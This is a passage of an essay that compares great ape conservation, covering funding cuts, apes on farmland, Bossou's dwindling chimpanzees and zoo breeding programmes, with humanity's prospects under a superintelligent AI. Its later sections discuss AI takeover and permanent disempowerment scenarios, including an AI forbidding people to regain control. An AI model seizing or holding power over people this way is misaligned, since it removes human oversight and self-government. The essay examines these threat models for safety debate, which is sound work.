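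Nobody yet knows how many apes have died because of these cuts. Mukpo describes a review of the cuts' effects, but it was based on interviews in Bangladesh, Peru, Kenya, Colombia and Vietnam, which have no wild great apes, and its lead authors used to work for USAID. *100 conservation projects are looking for funding after USAID’s closure* (Mongabay, October 2026) reported that the cuts affected wildlife patrols, among other work. Some groups have found other donors, and the director of one that lost over $2 million told bioGraphic that the cuts were damaging "but by no means catastrophic". A short gap in patrols may do little harm if hunters don't notice it, but it could do a lot if former guards take up hunting.

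War can undo protection even when there is money to pay for it. In January 2025 the rebel group M23 captured Goma, the largest city near Virunga National Park. By the end of April, poaching was intensifying in the parts of the park that M23 occupied, according to a headline in Mongabay's *Gorillas News*. The poachers were not necessarily killing gorillas, since most snares are for other animals. Within a few months, Virunga lost control of some of its land and also lost a major funder, USAID, which had helped to protect habitat in the park for about a third of the world's mountain gorillas.

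Outside money can still help during a war if both sides let conservationists work. In the late 1990s, when Rwandan and Ugandan forces occupied eastern Congo, an American anthropologist working for USAID persuaded Congolese officials to let foreign donors keep supporting parks in the occupied area. She told bioGraphic that she could do this only because the agency backed her.

### Popular rescues and untested methods

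Some of the money that reaches apes helps individuals more than populations. Rescue and rehabilitation took 18% of orangutan spending in Kalimantan. Spending there on moving orangutans and releasing them into forests quadrupled between 2000 and 2019, to $2.8 million a year, although between 20% and 80% of released animals die. Photographs of rescued infants are much more appealing than photographs of a forest that rangers have protected from loggers.

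Cutting rescue budgets wouldn't necessarily free money for patrols. Rescue groups argue that many of their donors care mainly about animal welfare and wouldn't have paid for other conservation work. In the University of Kent's *One billion dollars insufficient to halt orangutan decline* (2022), Julie Sherman, who also co-wrote the orangutan paper, points out that releases can matter for species with very few animals left in the wild. Meijaard worries that rescues also do harm. He says that people see less reason to keep a patch of forest once its orangutans are gone, and that villagers resent how much outsiders spend on apes while offering the villagers nothing.

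Conservationists often don't know which of their methods work. *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates* (Junker, Petrovan and colleagues, 2020) found that only 80 of about 13,000 studies from specialist primate journals and newsletters tested whether a conservation measure was effective. Experts had listed 162 possible measures, of which researchers had tested 66. An expert panel judged the evidence too weak to assess 52 of those, which left 14 measures with a verdict, fewer than one in ten of those listed. The panel rated none of the measures as ineffective, probably more because failures are hard to publish than because primate conservation works well.

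Conservation measures are difficult to test because apes breed slowly and are hard to count, so a study may need to run for much longer than the grant that pays for it. In an emergency, conservationists also often try several measures at once and then can't separate their effects. Still, not knowing what works can't explain most of the failure to protect apes. The panel rated regular anti-poaching patrols, snare removal and a permanent research station as likely to help, and these usually cost less than rescues. But donors don't always want to pay for them. Experts on western chimpanzees told one interviewer that donors clearly preferred projects combining conservation with local development over law enforcement, even though there was little evidence that the combined projects worked.

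### Too little concern, or a failure to coordinate

People may not pay more to protect apes because they don't care enough about them, or because enough people care but can't organise themselves to pay. A single AI would not have the second problem, but it might still not give up even a small amount of resources for people's sake.

Suppose that *N* people each value keeping a forest at *v* dollars a year on average, and that keeping it costs *C*. If *N* × *v* is less than *C*, people value the forest too little for even perfect coordination to save it. If *N* × *v* is greater than *C*, they could all be better off by sharing the cost, but each has a reason to let the others pay. Someone who would gladly give 43 cents to keep all 47,000 square kilometres of Bornean forest knows that 43 cents alone protects less than six square metres.

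A gap between what people say they would pay and what they give is consistent with both explanations. For example, Mongabay's *Consumers willing to pay sharp premium for wildlife-friendly palm oil claims study* (2015) describes research suggesting that a 15% premium could lead a 32,000-hectare plantation to keep up to 6,000 hectares for wildlife. If shoppers said they would pay that much but then bought the cheaper oil, they might have exaggerated in the survey because answering didn't commit them to paying, or they might have meant it but seen no point in paying more when no one else did.

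A better test would make each person's payment depend on other people's. Organisers could ask for pledges that they collect only if the total is enough to protect a particular forest. A government could hold a binding vote on a small tax for the same purpose. If people who gave nothing on their own made the pledge or voted for the tax, coordination was the obstacle. If they still refused, they probably cared too little, or didn't trust anyone to protect the forest with their money.

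The evidence so far is mixed on whether protection falls short because donors fail to coordinate or because they care more about other things. Donors' enthusiasm for rescues fits the coordination explanation, since one person's gift can visibly help one orangutan whatever other donors do. But it fits equally well with people caring about individual animals and not much about the species. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, 12 donors promised at least $1.5 billion for the countries of the Congo basin by 2025, and they met the target, so governments can coordinate on a sum of that size. Britain promised £200 million by 2029 but had provided only £39.8 million by 2024, and it made its latest aid cuts to free money for defence. That looks more like a decision to put other spending first than a failure to coordinate.

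Buying out plantation leases would cost each person very little, but millions of people or several governments would have to contribute, so coordination is probably a bigger obstacle than the low priority given to protecting apes. Low priority better explains the aid cuts. Neither explains what happened in Virunga, where people were willing to pay but the government they relied on had lost control of the land.

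## Apes that survive in farmland, plantations and logged forest

Many great apes live outside parks, in places with little money for protection. *Apes in the Anthropocene* (Hockings, McLennan and colleagues, 2015) reports that in West African countries, between 45% and 81% of chimpanzees live outside protected areas. More than 80% of orangutans live on land that people have transformed or in forests that people also use, some of which are legally protected. Most of these apes still live among trees, but some spend part of the day in maize fields, orchards or oil palm.

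Hockings and colleagues argue that apes can be highly flexible as long as people don't persecute them and some natural forest remains. They doubt that heavily farmed land can support a viable population in the long term. The evidence for flexibility is also biased. Hunted apes flee from people, so researchers can hardly study them, and nearly everything scientists know about how apes cope with farmland comes from places where local people don't kill them.

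### How apes get by among people

Chimpanzees that start eating crops usually begin with fruit, and over the years they add roots and staple foods. At Bossou, in south-eastern Guinea, chimpanzees dig up cassava when wild food is short. At Bulindi, in Uganda, where farmers often harass them, chimpanzees take more risks to get crops when there is less wild fruit.

Chimpanzees also seem to judge how dangerous a field is. Bossou's chimpanzees stay closer together when feeding on guarded crops than when feeding on wild fruit, but not in abandoned orchards. In Uganda's Kibale National Park, parties that went into croplands contained more males and made fewer loud calls than parties in the middle of their range. Elsewhere in Kibale, chimpanzees raid maize at night, when nobody is guarding it.

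Bossou's chimpanzees cross roads every day. The bolder and higher-ranking animals change position depending on the traffic, and adult males stand guard when people are near. As of 2015, there was no evidence that any of these chimpanzees had died or been injured while crossing. Other groups may be at greater risk. Tellier, Druelle and colleagues (2025) warn in *Running the Risk* that roads do the most harm to chimpanzees outside protected areas.

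Some apes also learn about snares. A few chimpanzees at Bossou can disarm them, and mountain gorillas sometimes threaten or bite companions who go near one. But 21% of chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo forest had limb injuries from snares, as did 16% of the mountain gorillas at Karisoke. Many of the injured animals survived by finding new ways to eat, such as using a foot or the mouth in place of a missing hand.

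Miranda Gilbert and Ammie Kalan of the University of Victoria screened nearly 2,500 studies and reviewed 96 to find the consequences of such changes in all seven great ape species, according to Mongabay's *As apes adapt to human disturbance, their new behaviors also put them at risk* (2025). The most common responses were eating crops, changing where apes nested or how often they reused a nest, and travelling on roads and paths. The nesting changes had no recorded ill effects. Eating crops and using paths brought apes into conflict with people, which led to stress, injuries and deaths.

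Much of the danger to these apes now comes from farmers' reactions, and a small risk on each visit adds up for an animal that returns often. In Kalimantan, about 5% of villagers said they had killed or tried to kill an orangutan that came into a garden. If one visit in 20 led to an attack, an orangutan that made 14 visits would have a 51% chance of being attacked at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The apes might still not have done better by staying out of the fields, because some might have starved.

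### Orangutans in Sabah

*Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest* uses nest counts to compare orangutan densities in three kinds of habitat in Sabah, in northern Borneo. Forest recovering from earlier logging had 2.32 orangutans per square kilometre, and forest where companies had recently taken most of the remaining timber had 2.35. Patches of forest left inside oil palm plantations had only 0.82.

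Orangutans were more common where the canopy was taller, so a plantation owner who leaves tall trees standing probably helps them. But population models suggest that a Bornean orangutan population needs at least 200 to 250 animals to last, more than the minimum of 100 that conservationists often use. That many orangutans would need roughly 240 to 300 square kilometres of such forest patches, close enough together for the animals to move between them, and few plantations leave nearly that much.

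The nest counts measured only the short-term effect of the latest logging. Aerial surveys reported in *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* cover a longer period, from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. Orangutan populations stayed roughly stable in large, managed forests, including logged ones. Some populations in forest fragments surrounded by oil palm shrank by up to about 30%.

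This supports what Rachel Ikemeh, a Nigerian conservationist, told Mongabay when she commented on Gilbert and Kalan's review. She said there are ways to combine conservation with economic growth, but that large-scale industrial land conversion "is not one of them."

Orangutans may also survive in disturbed habitat more easily in Sabah than elsewhere. Their subspecies may be unusually good at living on tough, poor food, because droughts are more severe in north-eastern Borneo. Sumatran orangutans have a less flexible diet. *Densities of Bornean orang‐utans* warns that orangutans probably won't survive in forest fragments anywhere if people keep killing them.

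### Bulindi and Bossou

About 20 chimpanzees live in small patches of forest among farms at Bulindi, Uganda. They are one of several such groups between two large forests, Budongo and Bugoma. Between 2011 and 2013, the primatologist Maureen McCarthy and colleagues collected chimpanzee dung across this mostly unprotected landscape and identified 182 individuals by their DNA. They found that the chimpanzees lived in at least nine groups, and their two estimates of the total population were 256 and 319. An earlier estimate based on nests was less than a third as high. Apes on farmland can be much more numerous than conservationists assume.

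The people living around Bossou's chimpanzees were more tolerant of them. By local tradition, some families regard chimpanzees as reincarnated ancestors, and A.P.E.S. wiki's *Bossou*, a page in a database of ape research sites, confirms that people there do not hunt them. Villagers celebrated when a chimpanzee was born in 2020. Kyoto University researchers have followed the group since 1976 and have recorded nearly every birth, death and disappearance.

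| Year | Chimpanzees at Bossou | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 17 | Probably an undercount, as the animals still avoided people |
| 1976 | 21 | Continuous research begins |
| 1979–80 | About 20 | Nearby groups probably died out during the 1980s |
| 2004 | 14 | A flu-like epidemic had killed five in 2002 or 2003 |
| 2016 | 8 | Four are females aged about 56 to 61 |
| 2018 | 7 | Three of the four females were already over 50 in 2017 |
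| 2025 | 3 | One is Jire, a female aged about 67 |

The taboo stopped people from killing chimpanzees but not from clearing forest. Farmers cut down or degraded most of it, especially when many people moved into the area during the civil war in neighbouring Liberia. The chimpanzees were left with a few square kilometres of forest, cut off by savanna and fields from the larger population in the Nimba Mountains. The last male to join them came in 1982. In 2017 the Green Corridor Project's *The Chimpanzees of Bossou* reported that no female had moved in for four decades. This is a serious problem because young female chimpanzees normally leave the group they were born in, and females from other groups take their place.

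Scientists analysed nearly 1,000 dung samples collected over 15 years on the Guinean side of the Nimba mountains and found at least 136 chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Guinea's crab-fishing chimps are in good health, study shows, but threats loom* (2023). Unlike the chimpanzees at Bossou, these still moved between groups. The scientists considered the population viable, though companies hope to mine iron ore in the same mountains.

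The Bossou group might have lasted much longer without the epidemic, which isolation didn't cause. But a healthy population should have been able to recover from the loss. If the 14 survivors had increased by 2% a year, there would have been 20 again by about 2022. Instead, their number halved roughly every nine and a half years. In 1997 researchers began planting a strip of trees, four kilometres long and 300 metres wide, across the savanna to link Bossou with Nimba. The link hasn't saved the group, and *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use* describes its decline as irrecoverable.

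### Why an ape's presence can mislead

The ages of Bossou's chimpanzees were a better guide to the group's future than its size. The group stayed at about 20 for more than 20 years after 1976, which made it reasonable to think that it could live alongside farmers indefinitely. But in each of five seasons sampled between 1999 and 2016 for research on tool use, it had five or six chimpanzees over the age of 30 and only two to five between eight and 30. By 2017 seven chimpanzees were still alive, but the group's future depended mainly on its only female under 50.

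Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for losses that are already likely but haven't happened yet. Great apes can build up a large debt because adults live so long. Suppose a group of 20 adults stops breeding and 5% of the survivors die each year. Half will still be alive after 13 years. A visitor would see adults feeding, grooming and building nests, and might not notice that there were no infants.

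A smaller shortfall is even harder to spot. If each female leaves 0.8 breeding daughters on average instead of one, the population shrinks by a fifth per generation. With 25-year generations, that is about 0.9% a year. A group of 20 would lose fewer than two animals during a ten-year study, and one good year for births could hide the loss.

High ape density can also be misleading. Hockings and colleagues expect forest clearing to squeeze apes into smaller and smaller pockets, sometimes at unusually high densities, where they survive for a while but are unlikely to last. When people clear one patch, the surviving apes may crowd into the next and make it look like excellent habitat. This may partly explain why orangutan density in Sabah's newly logged forest was as high as in the recovering forest nearby.

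An orangutan eating palm fruit in a plantation may have grown up in a larger forest next door. Steady arrivals from that forest could keep up the number of orangutans in the plantation even if more die there than are born. If someone then cleared the forest because orangutans seemed to manage well in oil palm, both populations could disappear.

Finding out requires recording births, deaths and movements for long enough to tell whether females replace themselves. As of 2015, nobody had compared these rates across sites with different amounts of human disturbance. Until someone does, the apes between Budongo and Bugoma are good evidence that several hundred chimpanzees can live among farms, but weaker evidence that the population will last another century.

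### What people leave, and what they tolerate

Apes on human land survive mainly because of decisions people make for reasons unrelated to apes. A company leaves steep or swampy forest standing because planting there wouldn't pay, and a farmer keeps a few fruit trees for the household. Beliefs can also help, as at Bossou and along the coast of Gabon and Congo, where custom forbids eating chimpanzees.

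Tolerance often depends on how much people lose to the apes. Mongabay reports that where chimpanzees eat crops of little commercial value, farmers may not see them as pests, while in other places people chase, trap or kill them. Farmers also react less to orangutans where other animals do more damage to crops. A tolerant village could therefore become dangerous for apes if a fruit that nobody used to sell became a cash crop, even if the apes behaved as before.

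People can reduce crop losses without killing apes. At Budongo, a man patrolling the edge of a field with a stick deterred chimpanzees very effectively, although it took up a lot of his time. In northern Sumatra, researchers randomly chose farms to try noise cannons and nets that blocked orangutans' routes through the trees. Orangutans ate fewer crops on these farms, while crop losses rose on the comparison farms.

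Even a long tradition of tolerance has limits. In 2024 a chimpanzee at Bossou bit a woman working in a cassava field and carried her baby into the forest. The child died, and residents ransacked the research centre, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *Residents Ransack Guinea Chimpanzee Center after Animal Kills Infant*. The centre had recorded six chimpanzee attacks on people in the reserve since the start of that year. A local ecologist blamed a food shortage that was driving the chimpanzees out of the forest more often. People had caused much of that shortage by clearing the forest, and the chimpanzees' response to it put their relations with the village at risk.

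A weaker species can therefore survive without deliberate rescue if the stronger one leaves it somewhere to live and doesn't kill it, but it doesn't control the conditions it lives under. Chimpanzees can choose when to enter a maize field, and orangutans can choose which of the remaining trees to nest in, but neither can control how much forest stays standing, whether the patches connect, or what farmers will tolerate.

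People could in principle survive in the same way alongside a much more capable AI, even if it didn't care about them. The AI would have to leave them enough farmland, energy and clean water, and keep doing so as its own needs changed. People live even longer than apes, so their numbers would also be a poor early warning of trouble. A human population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls below replacement, because so many of its members are young.

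## Survival under management in zoos, sanctuaries and reserves

Apes on farmland depend on the land people leave them, but they still find their own food and choose their own mates. In zoos and most sanctuaries, people feed them and control their breeding. Several thousand great apes live like this, mostly safe from hunters and hunger. Their lives are the closest existing model for a future in which an AI keeps people alive and comfortable but makes the important decisions.

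### The captive population

The figures below are for 2020 and come from *The Welfare and Status of Captive Apes* by Farmer, Unwin and Caurant.

| Great ape | European zoos | United States, all kinds of captivity | African sanctuaries | Asian rescue centres and sanctuaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 755 | 1,403 | 1,261 | – |
| Gorillas | 449 | 350 | 75 | – |
| Orangutans | 324 | 267 | – | 1,095 |
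| Bonobos | 134 | 90 | 70 | – |
| Total | 1,662 | 2,110 | 1,406 | 1,095 |

Only 244 of the American chimpanzees lived in accredited zoos, while 659 lived in accredited sanctuaries and 310 in laboratories. Many zoos, especially in Asia, don't report their numbers, so the true world total is higher than the table shows. About 800 western lowland gorillas live in registered zoos worldwide, according to *Genotyping contemporary captive and historical wild western lowland gorillas* (Morris, King and colleagues, 2026). That is about one for every 400 in the wild.

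### Who decides what

| Decision | Accredited zoo | Sanctuary | Reserve or park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Keepers | Keepers | The apes, from whatever grows there |
| Daily movement | The apes, within an enclosure that keepers open and close | The same, sometimes with some forest | The apes, up to the edge of the forest |
| Mates and births | A breeding programme | Managers, who usually prevent births | The apes |
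| Moving elsewhere | A breeding programme | Managers and wildlife officials | The apes, unless people capture them |
| Medical care | Vets | Vets | Usually none, though vets treat some habituated gorillas |
| Death | Sometimes vets, by euthanasia | Sometimes vets, by euthanasia | Mostly disease, injury, old age or hunters |

A wild female gorilla leaves her birth group at about eight years old and may change groups again later. She tends to prefer experienced males with good ranges, according to the European zoo association's *EAZA Best Practice Guidelines for the Western lowland gorilla* (Bemment, Abelló and colleagues, 2024). In accredited American zoos, a committee makes this choice through a Species Survival Plan, which sets out which animals should breed and with whom (L.A. Zoo, 2025). The gorilla plan guides 51 zoos, according to Gorilla SSP's *The Gorilla Species Survival Plan*. The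 11 gorillas at Louisville Zoo came from seven other zoos, and a staff member told The Daily Mining Gazette (2026) that it "really doesn't matter" which zoo is listed as an animal's owner.

Under the same plan, zoos moved two young males, Gus and Bukavu, from Fort Worth to St. Louis. Saint Louis Zoo's *Two juvenile male western lowland gorillas Gus and Bukavu arrive safely* compares the move to young males leaving their families in the wild. The timing is similar, but wild males choose where to go.

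Humans also control breeding and the raising of infants. European zoos must consult the programme's coordinator before raising an infant by hand. If a zoo has a second case of a mother neglecting her infant, the guidelines suggest that it consider putting her on contraception until she has watched another female care for one. At Beauval zoo in France, six females in a colony of 15 chimpanzees were on contraceptives and two males had had vasectomies, according to *Impact of Aggression on Bystanders*. The Real News Network's *The chimpanzees paying the price in the global wildlife trade* reports that Sweetwaters, a sanctuary in Kenya, also puts its female chimpanzees on contraception.

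People may also decide when an ape dies. Zurich Zoo put down N'Gola, a 47-year-old gorilla with arthritis and heart disease who had been on painkillers for years, according to ABC News' *Beloved Zurich Zoo gorilla euthanized after years of declining health*. Most wild gorillas in that condition would have had no painkillers and died more slowly.

### Choosing pairs, and the males left over

Breeding programmes try to preserve as much of the first captive animals' genetic diversity as possible. They use a studbook, which records every animal's parents, to work out how closely any two animals are related. Two animals' kinship is the chance that a stretch of DNA picked at random from one and the matching stretch from the other descend from the same ancestral copy. It is 1/4 for full siblings with unrelated parents. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with the whole population. An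 animal with a low mean kinship carries rare genes, so managers usually want it to breed, but not with a close relative.

If *F* unrelated founders contribute equally, two copies of a gene picked at random have a 1/(2*F*) chance of coming from the same founding copy, so the population keeps 1 − 1/(2*F*) of the genetic diversity of the founders' source population. *Semen collection, evaluation, and cryopreservation in the bonobo (Pan paniscus)* reports that the zoo bonobos of Europe and America descend from 36 founders. Equal contributions from them would preserve 98.6% of that diversity, but some founders have far more descendants than others. If ten founders had supplied all the genes equally, the figure would be 95%.

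This method seems to work for gorillas. Morris and colleagues compared blood samples from 64 gorillas at two English zoos with skin from 76 that hunters shot in Africa, nearly all between 1927 and 1936. At ten genetic markers, the zoo gorillas were as diverse as the wild ones and showed no sign of inbreeding. But the zoo gorillas had less diversity in the DNA inherited only from mothers, and the two zoos hold only about a tenth of Europe's captive gorillas.

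Preserving genes this way leaves zoos with males they don't need. Gorillas usually live in groups with one breeding male and several females, but about half of all infants are male. In 2021 EAZA's zoos had 212 males and 250 females, according to a *Guardian* investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2021). If each breeding male lived with four females, the 250 females would need only about 60 males. Leaked documents showed that EAZA had considered culling, castration and long-term solitary housing for surplus males. Zoos had already tried castrating some young males, and *Morphological appearance and effects of castration on blackback gorillas* (Mestres-Torres, Abelló Poveda and Rodríguez-Teijeiro, 2022) examines how those males developed.

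Researchers led by the University of Zurich argue that contraception is ageing zoo populations and depriving adults of a basic part of their lives. But zoos that allow more births must find room for the young or kill some animals. According to EAZA's *Western lowland gorilla*, the European gorilla programme had 409 animals by September 2025, down from 463 in 2021, though changes in membership may explain part of the fall.

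### How captive apes fare

*How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?* (Birkett and Newton-Fisher, 2011) reports on 40 chimpanzees that lived in groups at six accredited zoos in the United States and Britain. Birkett watched each one for 30 hours and recorded 37 kinds of behaviour that are absent or rare in the wild. All 40 showed at least two. Most (83%) ate faeces, about half rocked back and forth, and a fifth bit themselves. The typical chimpanzee spent 4.4% of its time on abnormal behaviour, but one spent 62%. Newton-Fisher had seen none of these behaviours in 1,023 hours of watching wild chimpanzees in Uganda, although other researchers had occasionally recorded 17 of them in the wild.

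Birkett and Newton-Fisher called abnormal behaviour "endemic" in captivity. *Characterizing abnormal behavior in a large population of zoo-housed chimpanzees* (Jacobson, Ross and Bloomsmith, 2016) tested this claim by asking staff at 26 American zoos about 165 chimpanzees. Staff had seen abnormal behaviour in 64% of them during the previous two years. The figure fell to 48% when the count excluded eating faeces, which chimpanzees may simply learn from one another.

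The two results are less contradictory than they look. Many of the behaviours Birkett recorded took up only a minute or two in 30 hours, and a busy keeper could easily miss them. Jacobson and colleagues had a larger sample, but Birkett's direct observation is better at detecting rare habits. Both studies suggest that most zoo chimpanzees behave normally most of the time and that a minority have serious problems.

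Some of those problems may come from an animal's early life. In the American survey, chimpanzees not raised by their mothers had about three times the odds of showing abnormal behaviour other than eating faeces. Birkett and Newton-Fisher found no effect of rearing, but they knew the history of only 35 animals. Neither study can isolate the effect of losing control over one's life, because captivity also changes an ape's space, company, food and daily activity.

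The campaign group Born Free, which opposes keeping apes in zoos, makes a stronger case against the practice. Its *Jungle not jail for our closest cousins* lists chronic stress, obesity, heart disease and stillbirths among zoo apes, but doesn't show how common each problem is. It also reports that zoo guidelines recommend antidepressants for some apes. According to Farmer, Unwin and Caurant, zoo experts agree that giving apes some control matters, and rated apes' ability to avoid one another among the most important signs of welfare.

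Captivity can also be made less restrictive without returning apes to the wild. At the Center for Great Apes in Florida, tunnels connect 19 habitats, and the apes can choose to sleep indoors or outside. A sanctuary in Cameroon changed the furnishings in chimpanzee cages only five metres square, and attacks fell from 0.32 to 0.07 an hour.

### Longer lives and second chances

A captive ape is safe from snares, and vets can treat infections that might kill it in the forest. About 90% of the apes that arrive at the main African sanctuaries are sick and malnourished, yet these sanctuaries lost only 2% of their animals in 2020. The death rate is probably low because many of the animals are young, and 2020 may also have been a good year. It doesn't mean the apes will live unusually long, because if 2% died every year regardless of age, an ape would live another 50 years on average, which is implausible.

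Whether captivity lengthens apes' lives depends on which wild apes they are compared with. Captivity would have saved most of the gorillas that Ebola killed at Lossi, but Jire, a wild chimpanzee at Bossou, has reached about 67. Captivity can also be deadly when care is poor. Among chimpanzees that dealers sent from Africa to facilities in China, more than half of those that died were under ten.

Some captive apes return to the forest. Indonesian centres released more than 600 orangutans between 2007 and 2017, or about 55 a year. They also took in more than 50 newly rescued ones in 2019, so releases at the earlier rate would barely have kept up. Many released orangutans don't survive. Released apes must find food and avoid danger after years of people feeding and protecting them, and they may also harm the wild apes already living in the forest.

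Most sanctuary apes will never leave, because there is too little suitable forest for them, according to *The Status of Captive Apes*. Their living conditions are often hard to judge from outside. The review identified 56 sanctuaries in countries with wild apes, and independent inspectors had confirmed only 13% of them as meeting international standards.

Keeping individuals safe doesn't necessarily preserve a population. American sanctuaries don't breed chimpanzees, and Farmer, Unwin and Caurant expect their population to age and eventually die out after the last laboratory animals arrive. Zoos have nearly the opposite priority, since they need some apes to breed and others not to.

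### Apes in court

Some campaigners want courts to give apes rights of their own. They often seek a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding someone. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted one to Cecilia, a zoo chimpanzee, who later moved to a sanctuary in Brazil. American courts have been much less receptive. In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal on behalf of chimpanzees in a zoo (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). One justice, Elizabeth Welch, would have heard it because of the evidence that chimpanzees think, love and grieve (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*).

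A Pennsylvania court rejected a similar case about five elephants that October. Its reasoning in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026) begins, "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." State law lets any "person" seek the writ, and its general definition of a person includes companies and human beings but not elephants. That reading of the law didn't depend on intelligence, so better evidence about elephant minds wouldn't have changed the result.

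Apes have gained more from laws about what people must do for them. The US National Institutes of Health refused to send its last chimpanzees to a sanctuary because they were old and ill. A judge ruled the refusal unlawful, and the chimpanzees will move in 2027, according to Species Unite's *The last government-owned chimpanzees in US laboratories*. Humane World for Animals celebrated the decision in *Historic victory* (2026). The chimpanzees may well be better off, but people disagreed about whether to move them, and nobody could ask the animals whether the extra freedom was worth a stressful journey.

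### A human zoo

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible futures with superintelligent AI. In the "zookeeper" future, an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark suggests that it might keep them as curiosities, much as people keep pandas, and points out that people design zoos more for visitors than for pandas. In the "benevolent dictator" future, an AI also controls everything but tries to give people good lives. People have lost control in both futures, which differ in the AI's goals for them.

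Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that something closer to the second future is likely if AI development continues on its present course. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses control over the future for good, whether or not it survives. Nesov expects survival, provided that AIs care about people at least slightly, an assumption that needs its own defence. He then argues that life could be very good:

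1. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or bodies. It would therefore have no reason to treat people as farmers treat pigs, whose suffering is a side effect of getting something from them.
2. Once people could no longer threaten it, it could protect them cheaply.
3. It could use whatever resources it gave them extremely well. Their health and comfort would be limited mainly by the size of that share.

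Nesov puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion, so people would have a tiny share if they kept only their own. They could live well for a very long time but could never become the equals of the AIs in charge.

A commenter on the essay objects that this outcome needs a delicate balance, because AIs that valued people a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power. Another points out that even if AIs preserve humanity, people "don't get to choose what existence means." Nesov accepts a disturbing version of this, in which a stingy AI might let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He says this would still preserve the future of humanity.

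Zoos already treat the survival of a species separately from the interests of its members. The European Association of Zoos and Aquaria wants its gorillas to serve as an insurance population in case wild gorillas ever need new animals or genes, and to educate visitors, help raise money and support research. A gorilla can do all of this without having the mate or companions it would have chosen. People who hope that an AI will "preserve humanity" should therefore ask whether that means living people, human genes, human culture or people's ability to run their own affairs.

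### Who chooses what to preserve

Preservation raises similar problems even if people stay in charge. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that people were debating in July 2026, one path ends with 99% of the world in historic and nature preserves. Industry is concentrated in special economic zones, and many people move to arcologies (huge, dense settlements). Only about 18% of the world's land is protected today, and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030.

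There might be enough land, since indoor farms could replace many fields and AI industry might need less than 1% of the Earth's surface. Many of the preserves would also be lightly managed places where people could still live. But the scenario includes little detail about how an old neighbourhood would become a preserve. If its residents leave because their money buys more in an arcology, roofs will fall in and paths will disappear unless someone maintains them. If officials plan the change, they will have to decide which year's version of the neighbourhood to keep and what to do about residents who won't go. Leaving preservation to the market would probably favour rich communities, which could pay to preserve their own surroundings.

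A preserve can be good for wildlife, tourists or future generations and still be bad for the people who lived there, as the eviction of the Batwa from Bwindi shows. Even people who stay in a protected place may lose something. For example, rules that protect a town's historic character also limit what its residents can do with it.

### Catastrophe, compromise or good outcome

People who agree about what life under AI control would be like can still disagree about how bad it would be. The harshest view is that it would be a catastrophe even if everyone were healthy, because humanity would lose nearly everything it might have become. Those who find it tolerable usually compare it with extinction. Life under AI control could even look good compared with the present, since most people already have very little say in how the world is run and many are poor or ill.

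Whether people should risk extinction to keep control depends on how much they value survival without it. Score extinction as 0, a future under human control as 1 and comfortable survival without control as *s*. Suppose people can either accept disempowerment or take a gamble that keeps them in control with probability *p* and otherwise ends in extinction. Someone who wants the highest expected score should gamble if *p* is greater than *s*. A person who cares mainly about what humanity could do with billions of galaxies might set *s* at 0.01, and would then accept a 98% risk of extinction for a 2% chance of control. Someone who cares mostly about the people now alive might set *s* at 0.9 and refuse the gamble unless the chance of success was above 90%.

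Nesov argues that the choice need not be so stark, because humanity could postpone building superintelligence, perhaps for 1,000 years, and keep a much larger share of the future. He thinks the strongest reason to hurry is that people alive today might gain much longer lives, but he doesn't think that justifies the risk to everyone who could come later.

The experience of captive apes bears on only part of this dispute. Their welfare improves when they have more choice about where to go and whom to avoid, which suggests that some control matters even to animals with no idea of politics. But a gorilla that dislikes a locked door presumably doesn't know that a committee has planned its breeding. People would know that about themselves and could understand that someone else had set the limits on their descendants' future, so a comfortable life might feel humiliating to them in a way that it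 doesn't to a gorilla.

Being able to understand decisions made for them could also make dependence easier for people to bear. A vet can't explain an injection to a chimpanzee, but an AI could explain its decisions to people, ask for their consent and change its plans when they objected. Nesov argues that people's choices could still be their own in a world that a superintelligence had arranged, just as physics doesn't coerce human choices. This argument works for choices about work, friendship or where to live, but less well for a decision to take back control, which the AI would have to forbid if disempowerment were to be permanent.

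People born into a world managed by an AI might not mind it. That would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because an AI that controlled their upbringing could have taught them to be content. Similarly, an ape born in a zoo has never known the forest, so whether it tries to leave doesn't show its keepers whether it has lost anything.

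## Whether an AI would spare people because it is cheap to do so

Many people care a little about great apes, and a little has been enough to save some of them. Some people hope that a misaligned superintelligence would let humanity live for a similar reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People spend a small share of their resources on protecting animals that can do nothing for them.
2. An AI that came out of human civilisation would probably have at least some slight concern for people.
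3. A superintelligence would eventually command so many resources that keeping humanity alive would take only a tiny fraction of them.
4. So even slight concern would be enough to keep humanity alive.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a version of this in 2023 against Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, but he disagreed with Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were nearly certain that it would kill everyone.

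### How small the cost would be

In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because building up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate people depend on. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by about a month.

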